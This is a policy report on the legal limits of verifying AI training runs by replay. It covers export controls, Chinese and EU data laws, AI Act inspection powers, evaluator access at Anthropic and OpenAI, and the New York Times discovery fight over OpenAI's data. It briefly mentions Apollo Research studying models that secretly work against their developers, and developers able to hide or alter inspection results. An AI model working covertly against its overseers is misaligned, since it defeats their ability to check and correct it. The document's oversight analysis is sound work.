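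Two exemptions would cover most official inspections. One is for the official business of the US government, including any authorised activity of a federal agency and transactions under an agreement with the government. The other is for transactions required or authorised by an international agreement to which the United States is a party. The rule lists agreements with China on customs, criminal investigations, tax and scientific cooperation, but the list is not exhaustive, so an AI inspection agreement would qualify without amending the rule. The agreement would not have to be a treaty approved by the Senate. A non-binding declaration by two presidents might not count as an agreement, but the official-business exemption could still apply if a federal agency ran the inspections. A developer without an exemption can ask the Justice Department for a licence.

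### The 2024 Act on foreign adversaries

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 bars data brokers from giving sensitive data about even one American to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to an entity controlled by one of them. Sensitive data includes health details, private messages, religion, and information about anyone under 17. The child's hospital photograph that Hong and colleagues found would count as sensitive data if the child were American.

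The Act applies to few developers because it covers only data brokers, which are businesses that supply data for valuable consideration and did not collect it directly from the people concerned. A developer that scraped its data did not collect it directly, but it is not a data broker if it lets an inspector read a batch for free. The Act also excludes companies whose product or service is something other than the sensitive data, which describes most AI developers.

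The Act has no exemption for international agreements. If a US developer received a commercial benefit for admitting Chinese inspectors, the Justice Department's rule might exempt the inspection, but the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, could still object. Congress could use the law that implements the agreement to resolve this uncertainty.

### Deemed exports

A developer may need a US export licence to show training data to a foreign inspector even if the data never leaves the country. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons. A release can be written, spoken or visual, so letting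 an inspector read a document counts as a release if the document reveals the controlled technology.

Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a design or a manufacturing process. The regulations do not cover published information, which includes most web text and technical articles. The risk comes from private material, such as process manuals that a chip company might give the developer for fine-tuning. A Chinese inspector who opened a batch containing those manuals could receive technology that the chip company would need a licence to send to China. The developer would have to find such documents before the visit and apply for a licence, which Commerce would probably refuse for advanced chipmaking.

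The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations govern defence data. They also treat disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but they take account of every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or is now a permanent resident. US policy is to deny licences for defence exports to China, so a developer with military customers could not expect to show their technical files to a Chinese team.

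An inspector may also want to read the training program to confirm that it does only what the developer declared. The deemed-export rule covers human-readable source code but not the compiled code that a machine runs. The control list does not name ordinary code for training language models, so showing it to an inspector who is a Chinese citizen would usually require no licence, unless the inspector's employer is on a list of restricted parties.

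Checkpoints, which contain a model's weights, have come closer to export control than training data has. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. A future government could revive the control, which could affect inspections because the inspector needs a checkpoint for every segment.

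Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests reducing the exposure by having software do the checking instead of people, who remember what they see. The software can be written to keep nothing beyond the agreed result, and both sides can examine it in advance. If such a program read the chip company's manuals during a replay and reported only a pass, the inspector would learn nothing about making chips, and no technology would be released that required a license.

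Export controls can also apply to equipment the inspector brings. A US team might want to take its own replay machine to Hangzhou. Bit-for-bit replay with Xia and colleagues' method requires the same type of chip as the original run, and sending an advanced AI chip to China normally requires a licence. The regulations have an exception for equipment that US agencies use officially, but it would not cover a private auditor or a team that planned to leave the machine behind.

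### China's limits on giving data to foreign authorities

Two Chinese laws from 2021 bar companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, translated in Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information*, applies this ban to personal information. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, translated in China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), extends it to all kinds of data. Both articles require Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity.

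Neither article contains a minimum volume or an exception for public information. A US inspector would need approval to receive one page of a Chinese encyclopaedia from a developer's archive, even though anyone in America can read the same page online. The ban applies when data stored in China is given to a foreign authority, even if the data never leaves the country, so it covers an inspector reading a screen in Hangzhou. In serious cases, a company that breaks Article 36 can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence.

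Even a pass-or-fail result may need approval, because China's Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, and a replay result stored on the developer's server is such a record. Chinese officials could read the law more narrowly, but a developer would want that interpretation in writing before giving the result to a US agency.

It is unclear who counts as a foreign law enforcement body under Article 36. An agency that can fine companies for breaking AI rules probably does, but a treaty organisation with no power to punish anyone might not. Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) says Article 36 might also cover foreign parties gathering evidence for civil suits. If so, a private auditor whose findings could end up in court should also be cautious. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) treats Article 36 as a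 blocking statute (a law that stops companies from obeying foreign orders) and groups it with Commerce Ministry rules against foreign laws that reach into China.

China has other rules for data leaving the country, whoever receives it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, must carry out a security assessment before a company exports "important data", meaning data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Under rules from March 2024, a company has to treat data as important for this purpose only if the authorities have told it so or published a list that includes the data. Beijing's free trade zone issued such a list in August 2024, and AI training data is one of the fields it covers.

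The March 2024 rules also set thresholds for personal information. In general, a company needs a security assessment if it exports ordinary personal information on more than a million people in a calendar year, or sensitive information on more than 10,000. Below those levels it needs a standard contract or a certification, unless it exports no sensitive information and the data covers fewer than 100,000 people. A segment of 400,000 documents would reach 100,000 people if one document in four named someone not already counted. The regulator counts remote access from abroad as an export, so a US team could not avoid these rules by logging in from Washington.

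China has its own version of the deemed export. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data and applies when a Chinese company provides a controlled item to a foreign person, as well as when the item crosses the border. A Chinese developer would therefore also have to check its batches for controlled technology before a US team arrived. State secrets law could prevent the team from seeing some batches at all.

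### Two inspections compared

Suppose the US team in Hangzhou and the Chinese team in California both work for their governments and pay nothing for access, and neither batch contains defence data or state secrets. They would need the following permissions.

| What the inspector gets | US inspector at the Chinese developer | Chinese inspector at the US developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a batch on site | Chinese approval under both 2021 laws, whatever the batch contains | An export licence if the batch contains controlled technology, otherwise probably none |
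| Takes a copy home | The same approval, plus a security assessment for important data or large amounts of personal information | The same export licence, since taking the technology home is an actual export |
| Learns only pass or fail | Approval on a literal reading of Article 36 | Probably none |
| Works under an agreement between the two governments | Approval through whatever channel the agreement sets up | No bulk-data problem, but controlled technology still needs a licence or a new exception |

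Without an agreement, the Chinese inspector would face fewer legal obstacles than the American one, because US law does not restrict most unpaid disclosure of public web text. The US government could still refuse a visa or tighten the rule, and it would have little reason to keep allowing such disclosure if China refused American inspectors. The reciprocity wording in the two Chinese laws gives both governments a basis for exchanging permissions.

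European data could complicate the visit to California. The EDPB says that a company outside the EU can be subject to the GDPR for a particular use of data, for example when it offers services to people in Europe, and must then follow the GDPR's transfer rules (Chapter V) when it passes that data to anyone outside the EU. If the US developer had trained on its European users' conversations, giving a Chinese agency a batch containing them would be a transfer to China, which has no adequacy decision. An agreement between the US and China would not bind the EU, so the developer would need a separate legal ground for transferring those conversations.

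### The chemical weapons precedent

The closest treaty precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Under it, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enter private factories that hold trade secrets. Most visits are routine checks of declared plants, but a member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state where it suspects a violation.

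During a challenge inspection, the host may use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, so that the inspectors do not learn a commercial product's full recipe. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way.

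These measures resemble several features of replay. Choosing buildings at random is like choosing segments at random, and testing for listed chemicals is like running a program that scans a batch for forbidden material and reports only matches. States have therefore already accepted in a treaty that an inspector can draw a conclusion without seeing everything on the site. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 28 years, so nobody knows how well managed access works when a host has something to hide.

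Under the Convention, inspectors should preferably analyse samples on site but may send them to approved laboratories elsewhere. When the US Senate consented to ratification in April 1997, however, it required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory outside US territory. Congress repeated the ban in its 1998 implementing law, which also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Commerce Department's export regulations include a licence exception for the OPCW's inspection work, but it does not cover samples collected in the United States.

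For replay, this history supports having each state keep the material at home and admit foreign inspectors to test it there. It also suggests that the Senate might attach a similar condition to an AI treaty, since a copy of a frontier developer's training data would be worth far more to a rival than a sample from a chemical plant. Finally, it shows that the export regulations can accommodate inspections once a treaty exists.

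The comparison is weaker for testing. A plant manager can cover a control panel and still let the inspector take a valid sample from the pipe beside it, but a developer can't hide part of a batch because the replay needs every token. Training data can also contain personal details of thousands of people, so an agreement covering European data would have to provide rights for them, which the Convention never had to do for chemical samples. Inspectors can trust a laboratory in the host country partly because the OPCW tests laboratories regularly before it approves them, and the United States has had approved laboratories of its own. No organisation yet certifies computers for replay in this way.

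A sample condition would also limit where states could put a neutral cluster, such as the one Harack proposes, which both sides would oversee. Harack, Trager and colleagues think in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on training in data centres within a few years if they built such a facility and installed verification hardware. If the cluster were in Geneva, a US developer sending batches there would be exporting any controlled technology they contained, and a Chinese developer might need a security assessment. A European developer could rely on the EU's adequacy decision for Switzerland if a Swiss company ran the cluster, but not if an international organisation did.

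A US condition like the one from 1997 would rule out Geneva for American data. The two governments could instead build a centre in each country and use each one only for local runs. No training data would then cross a border, but each side's inspectors would have to trust a building on the other's territory.

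## Access that regulators and outside evaluators already have

Some EU officials can already demand AI training data under existing law. The AI Act, which the EU amended in 2026, gives them access to the datasets behind certain systems, and data protection authorities have an older power of access under the GDPR. In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. None of these arrangements mentions replay. There is no public record of an authority using the AI Act to obtain a training dataset, so the Act's reach can only be judged from its text.

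### Datasets behind high-risk systems

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. National market surveillance authorities check these systems once they are on sale. Their powers include requesting documents, evaluating systems and imposing fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Article 74(12) also requires developers to give these authorities "full access" to the training, validation and testing datasets they used for a high-risk system, according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 74*. The authorities can get this access remotely, for example through a programming interface with security safeguards. Because EU law imposes this duty, the developer can cite legal obligation as its GDPR basis for sharing personal data.

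The authorities' access is "limited to what is necessary to fulfil their tasks". One task is to check that the developer chose representative data and examined it for bias. An authority that suspects a hiring tool of disadvantaging women can mostly make this check by searching the dataset, without rerunning the training. It needs to rerun the training if it suspects that the developer has shown it the wrong dataset. The article covers the data the developer actually used, so the authority could reasonably argue that it may test whether it was shown that data.

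The authority would need more than the dataset to replay training. Article 74(12) also covers documentation, which might include the log of which examples went into each batch, but it does not mention checkpoints. The training program is source code, which Article 74(13) makes available only under stricter conditions. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and audits it can do with the data and documents, or found them insufficient. With in-place replay, the developer could run the program without showing it to anyone, but the authority would have to trust a program it had not read.

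Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed most of the requirements it lets authorities check. Those for listed uses such as hiring start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2028. Until then, few checks would require access to a dataset. The Act will require developers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale, but that duty does not cover the datasets. An authority that inspects a system late may therefore find only a description of the data.

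The reach of Article 74(12) is also unclear when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a Dutch firm fine-tunes a large American model to rank job applicants. The firm can hand over its own fine-tuning data but has never had the data used to train the original model. If the Dutch authority can't finish its investigation without information about that model, it can turn to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act at EU level. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office has 30 days to supply the information it considers relevant. That might be a description of the training data, which inspectors couldn't use for a replay.

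### What the AI Office can demand

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. An American developer that built a hiring tool on its own model and sold it in Europe would therefore answer to the AI Office. The Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in some areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products.

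The AI Act's new Article 75a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, lets the AI Office use the dataset and source-code powers "by simple request or by decision". A company may refuse a simple request, but anything it supplies must be correct. A decision is binding, though the company can challenge it in the Court of Justice. Developers with restricted data should insist on a decision, because a simple request does not create a legal obligation under the GDPR or satisfy a data licence that allows disclosure only when the law requires it.

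The AI Office can also inspect a company's premises in the EU, examine data on any medium and take copies. This power may matter more for replay than Article 74(12), because it is not limited to high-risk systems. The Act has banned certain manipulative techniques since February 2025. If the AI Office suspected a chatbot of using them, it could inspect the developer's Dublin office and copy any training records there relevant to the case. The express right to take copies should also help with the copyright problem that a handover creates.

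Article 75a covers only premises "located in the Union", but most training data for the largest models probably sits in data centres outside Europe. An inspector in Dublin might argue that the article also covers data on an American server if staff in the Dublin office can open it, since the Commission searches cloud storage in competition cases under similar wording. A developer could weaken that argument by not giving its European staff access to the data.

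Random inspections would also be difficult in countries where a judge has to authorise entry. The AI Office may act on its own initiative, before it has opened an investigation, but the judge must check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive and may ask what grounds there are for suspicion. An inspectorate that picks companies by lot has no such grounds, though it could still pick segments by lot once inside a company it suspected for other reasons.

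Article 75a(6) lets the AI Office order a company to keep all data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. This solves one of the problems that data protection law creates for replay, because a developer under such an order would have a legal obligation to keep its batches, and so a defence against most requests for erasure. But the order can only preserve data that still exists, so it can't supply batch logs that the developer never kept or hashes that it never handed over during training.

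The AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors, so it could hire people who know how to run a replay. It may use the information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. *Chapter IX* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists three companion articles, 75b to 75d, which cover company commitments, fines and periodic penalty payments, and safeguards.

Article 78, on confidentiality, has applied since August 2025 and binds outside experts as well as officials. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and may request only strictly necessary data. They must store it securely and delete it once they no longer need it, so an authority could not build its own library of training batches. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. That could allow the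 EU to share a replay result with a partner country, if doing so served the purposes of the Act.

The AI Office now accepts complaints from the public about the systems it supervises. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that people cannot use the new form to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties for general-purpose models.

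### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many different tasks. The EU AI Act has separate rules for these models and for the products built on them. Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for models, which it does through the AI Office. The Commission says its enforcement powers over the most advanced models have applied since 2 August 2026.

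Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation describes where the training data came from and how the developer selected and cleaned it, but does not include the data. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if this information is insufficient or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. It can then request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

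Neither article mentions training datasets. A developer could argue that the omission was deliberate, because the same legislators named training datasets in Article 74(12). The AI Office could reply that a training batch is "additional information" if it needs one to check a particular duty. It would have a good case if it doubted how much computing power a developer had used. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer that declared a figure just below the threshold would have had a reason to understate it. The AI Office could replay a few segments of the training run, measure the operations per step and multiply by the declared number of steps. This would check the figure for the declared run but would not reveal a secret second run.

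Recital 108 does not prevent such a check, because it concerns copyright. Under the recital, the AI Office should confirm that a developer has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training content, without assessing the data work by work. A replay to check computing power processes individual works but does not assess them.

### Data protection authorities

Article 58(1) of the GDPR lets a data protection authority obtain from any controller or processor access to all the personal data and information it needs for its tasks, without having to show that a system is high-risk. The authority can also carry out audits and enter premises, including those that house data-processing equipment. A company that denies access can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy.

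This power could support a replay if the purpose is to enforce data protection law. Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' public posts on the social network X to train Grok, a chatbot. X agreed not to use posts from a period of about three months that summer. In April 2025 the Commission opened an inquiry into whether the training had been lawful. Searching the training files would show whether they contained the excluded posts, but not whether X had handed over the right files. A replay could confirm that the files produced the declared weights. The Commission's announcements describe the subject of the inquiry but do not report that officials inspected any training data.

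A European authority may get nothing from a developer with no presence in Europe. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and what information it used for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. This put pressure on the company but did not give the authority access to the training data.

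The same officials may sometimes hold powers under both the AI Act and data protection law. For high-risk systems used in policing, border control, justice and elections, the AI Act requires member states to give the market surveillance role to their data protection authority or to a body with comparable independence. Such an authority could examine the same dataset under both laws, but neither law would let it check compliance with a treaty that limits computing power.

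### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in February and March 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers, and could decline individual requests, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models for this study.

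The access changed what METR could conclude. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also saw a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just short of a doubling and thought a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR relied on records and interviews, and had no independent way, such as a replay, to confirm that a training log was genuine.

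Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's published assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. Much as with the pass-or-fail result of an in-place replay, the public gets a conclusion from people who saw the evidence and has to decide whether to trust them.

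On 15 October, before that assessment ended, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team broader, "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists "compute or training information" among the things too commercially sensitive to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Whether they can open raw training batches or customers' conversations therefore depends on whether those teams can. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

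METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions suit a developer's secrets, but someone whose medical details were in a batch of training data would need other protections, such as a rule against copying documents or looking people up.

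### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on what an evaluation needs, the assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, "including model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). On paper, this is more explicit about training data than anything in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

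Each organisation's scope is narrower than that list. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December, on terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings.

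| Arrangement | Training material in scope | What the company can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal training metrics | Any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Whatever access like that of Anthropic's risk teams includes | Information in set categories, as Anthropic judges them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
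| METR at OpenAI | Samples of checkpoints and of the model's attempts at training tasks | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Checkpoints, source code and training data are most of what a replay needs, and METR's assignment comes closest to covering all three. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results, so the recorded attempts are part of the training data. METR will sample these attempts to look for bad behaviour, but to replay a training step it would need every attempt in the batch with its score, as well as the full state of the training program. Nobody has announced an assessment that reruns any training.

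Critics think the access falls short even for its stated purpose. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's further requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An inspector running replays would need the same right to publish requests and refusals, because a developer could otherwise hide an important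 segment by quietly refusing access to it.

The published terms give little detail about whose data the assessors will see. OpenAI's phrase "training and evaluation data" does not distinguish web text from licensed archives or users' chats. Transluce's terms cover payment, staff vetting, disputes and redactions in some detail, but do not mention customer content. If some of the training tasks began as prompts from real users, the transcripts would contain those users' words. Redaction keeps such material out of a published report, but only after the assessor has read it.

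Some data licences let contractors see the data if they work on the buyer's behalf. Goodfire might qualify, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Transluce would have more trouble qualifying because it takes no payment, controls its own report and will send the unredacted version to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A data seller could fairly call Transluce a third party, so OpenAI might need the seller's consent to show it a licensed archive, as it would for any other independent inspector.

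## What happened when courts ordered access to OpenAI's data

A court can order a company to show more than it would voluntarily show an evaluator. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles its case together with suits by other publishers and by authors. The publishers asked to search OpenAI's training data and its logs of users' conversations to find out how much of their journalism OpenAI had used to train its models and how often ChatGPT repeated it to users.

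Their lawyers and experts were looking for copied text and did not rerun any training, so the case cannot show whether replay would work on a developer's premises. It does show what can go wrong when the company under inspection controls the machines, and how American judges weigh the privacy of people outside the dispute.

The two sides disagree about much of what happened. The fullest public account is the publishers' request for sanctions against OpenAI, filed in July (News Plaintiffs, 2026). It presents only their side, and much of the testimony it relies on is redacted in the public copy. OpenAI denies misconduct.

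### The inspection room

In 2024 a group of authors suing OpenAI in a separate case, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, agreed with the company on rules for viewing its training data. Futurism describes this as the first time OpenAI let outsiders see the data. The authors' representatives had to go to a secure room at the company's San Francisco headquarters and use a computer with no internet connection. They had to show identification, sign a visitors' log and a non-disclosure agreement, and leave their own devices outside. They might be allowed to take notes, but they could not copy any of the data.

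The publishers ended up with a similar arrangement. In February 2024 the Times asked for a list of every item in the training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect whatever pretraining data it could find "after a reasonable search". At a hearing that September, it told the court that it had no tools for searching the datasets efficiently and proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the publishers could run their own searches on laptops it supplied. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, questioned why it was more practical for the publishers to do the searching, but she ordered OpenAI to set up the room.

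On 2 November the publishers complained to the court of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress. On 20 November they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines (computers simulated in software) set aside for the inspection.

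In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI instead says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's set-up, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using to store its searches. OpenAI says that no data was lost and that the Times only had to run the searches again.

On either account, work done on the host's machine disappeared after the host changed something. The publishers lost time, but an inspector running a replay would have a more serious problem, because a developer that can change the machine might also be able to change the result. The inspector would need safe storage for its own work and a log, which the developer could not edit, of every change to the machine.

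Searches in the room could find an article in a dataset, but they couldn't show that OpenAI had trained a model on that dataset or disclosed all the datasets it used. For that, the publishers had to rely on OpenAI's statements and on the court's power to punish false ones. A replay of the training could have tested the link between the data and the model, but it would have needed much more computing power than a few laptops have.

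### Searches that OpenAI had already run

After the results were erased, the publishers spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself. They now say that OpenAI had already searched its training data for their articles as part of Project Giraffe, an internal effort dealing with regurgitation (a model's repetition of text it was trained on). The publishers first received the project's name in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. OpenAI handed over some of the project's datasets a year later.

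The publishers say they learned what Giraffe's tools could do only in April 2026, six weeks after the period for gathering evidence had closed, when Vincent Monaco testified for a second time. Monaco was the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf. Wang had ordered the second session after finding that Monaco was poorly prepared for the first and that objections during his testimony had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

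OpenAI told the court in February 2025 that the Giraffe tool did not do what the publishers were asking for. It later described the project as an attempt to answer a different but closely related question. The public copy of the motion hides most of Monaco's answers, so an outsider can't tell who is right.

If the publishers are right, they spent months flying experts across the country to look for answers that OpenAI already had. Any inspector depends on the developer to disclose which records and tools exist. An inspection scheme could require the developer to provide a sworn list of both before the first visit, so that the inspector could at least hold the developer to that list.

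### The order to keep deleted conversations

OpenAI routinely keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations, but it promises to remove those that users delete. In January 2024, the Times asked OpenAI to preserve its models' output. OpenAI replied the next month that keeping everything indefinitely would be inappropriate and unworkable. OpenAI says the Times then raised no objection for ten months.

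In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to stop the deletions, but she declined to order "wholesale preservation". They asked again on 12 May, this time accusing OpenAI of destroying large batches of conversations in response to events in the lawsuit. The next day, before OpenAI had answered the accusation, she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

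Three days later, in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), the judge refused to reconsider her order. She was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete their conversations, so the surviving logs would understate the copying.

In an objection filed on 3 June, OpenAI (2025) argued that nobody had produced evidence of such behaviour. It read the publishers' own filings as showing that at least 99.994 per cent of the conversations they wanted preserved had nothing to do with their claims. It said it already had tens of billions of conversations to sample from. It also argued that people told ChatGPT about illnesses, relationships and household finances, and relied on being able to delete what they had written. OpenAI added that the reasoning made even less sense for businesses that reach its models through their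 own software, because they cannot ask it to delete particular logs. It denied deleting anything in response to the lawsuit.

Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they were infringing copyright. Wang had meanwhile approved OpenAI's proposed test of whether the conversations marked for deletion differed from the rest. The publishers' motion describes the results, but they are redacted in the public copy.

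The order covered consumer accounts, small-team subscriptions and most business traffic through OpenAI's API, but not Enterprise or Edu plans. OpenAI put the preserved conversations in a separate store that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. Its duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. It still holds some data from April to September 2025, but it no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

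A replay archive would create the same conflict between evidence and deletion. The court put the evidence first for a few months, based on an inference about how some users behave. An American court order is not a "legal obligation" under the GDPR, so OpenAI could probably have refused European users' erasure requests only under the exception for legal claims. In its own FAQ, OpenAI asked whether the order violated the GDPR but did not answer directly. It wrote that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards.

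The parties also disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed. In June 2025 it told the court that it was preserving the text of new consumer and business conversations. The publishers say that it kept deleting logs and took no steps to comply, and that during the lawsuit it compressed tens of billions more into an unsearchable form. In February 2026 Wang said there was an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied.

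The publishers had also suggested a less drastic alternative to keeping everything. OpenAI holds recent logs in searchable form for about 30 days, and the publishers asked it to search each month's logs for their articles before deleting or compressing the logs. OpenAI replied that it lacked the technology, which the publishers now say was false. An inspector could similarly replay segments soon after training, before many erasure requests arrive.

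### How 120 million conversations became 20 million

OpenAI says the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion logged conversations, in May 2025. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and offered to provide 20 million after removing personal details. The publishers accepted but kept the right to ask for more.

In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample of 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the company also offered summary data on how people had used ChatGPT in the sample. If OpenAI's figure of 99.994 per cent for irrelevant conversations also holds for the sample, only about 1,200 of the 20 million had any bearing on the claims.

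The publishers refused, and on 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. In a letter opposing OpenAI's request for reconsideration, News Plaintiffs (2025) called the company's privacy concern a "pretext". Wang was also suspicious, writing that OpenAI would not have spent time and money removing personal details from all 20 million conversations if it had never meant to hand them all over.

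The publishers had cited Anthropic, which was handing over 5 million exchanges in a different copyright case. OpenAI (2025) answered that Anthropic was doing so voluntarily, so no judge had ruled on whether a company must hand over irrelevant conversations. OpenAI then appealed to Stein. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale was incompatible with the federal rule requiring demands for evidence to be proportionate.

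Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) summarises his reasons. He accepted that users had a privacy interest but thought Wang had protected it well enough. She had cut the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI was removing personal details, and a protective order already limited what the publishers could do with evidence in the case. He also considered conversations containing no journalism relevant, because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence.

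OpenAI had relied on a 2010 ruling about wiretaps in an insider-trading case. Stein said those recordings were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI. He also found no legal authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence.

On that last point, American procedure differs from European data protection law, which asks whether a less intrusive way exists. OpenAI's offer to run searches resembles the pass-or-fail result of an in-place replay, and the American court was free to refuse the offer. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, such offers have a practical problem because a party cannot check whether a search was complete if its opponent controls the tools, the index and the rules for what counts as a match.

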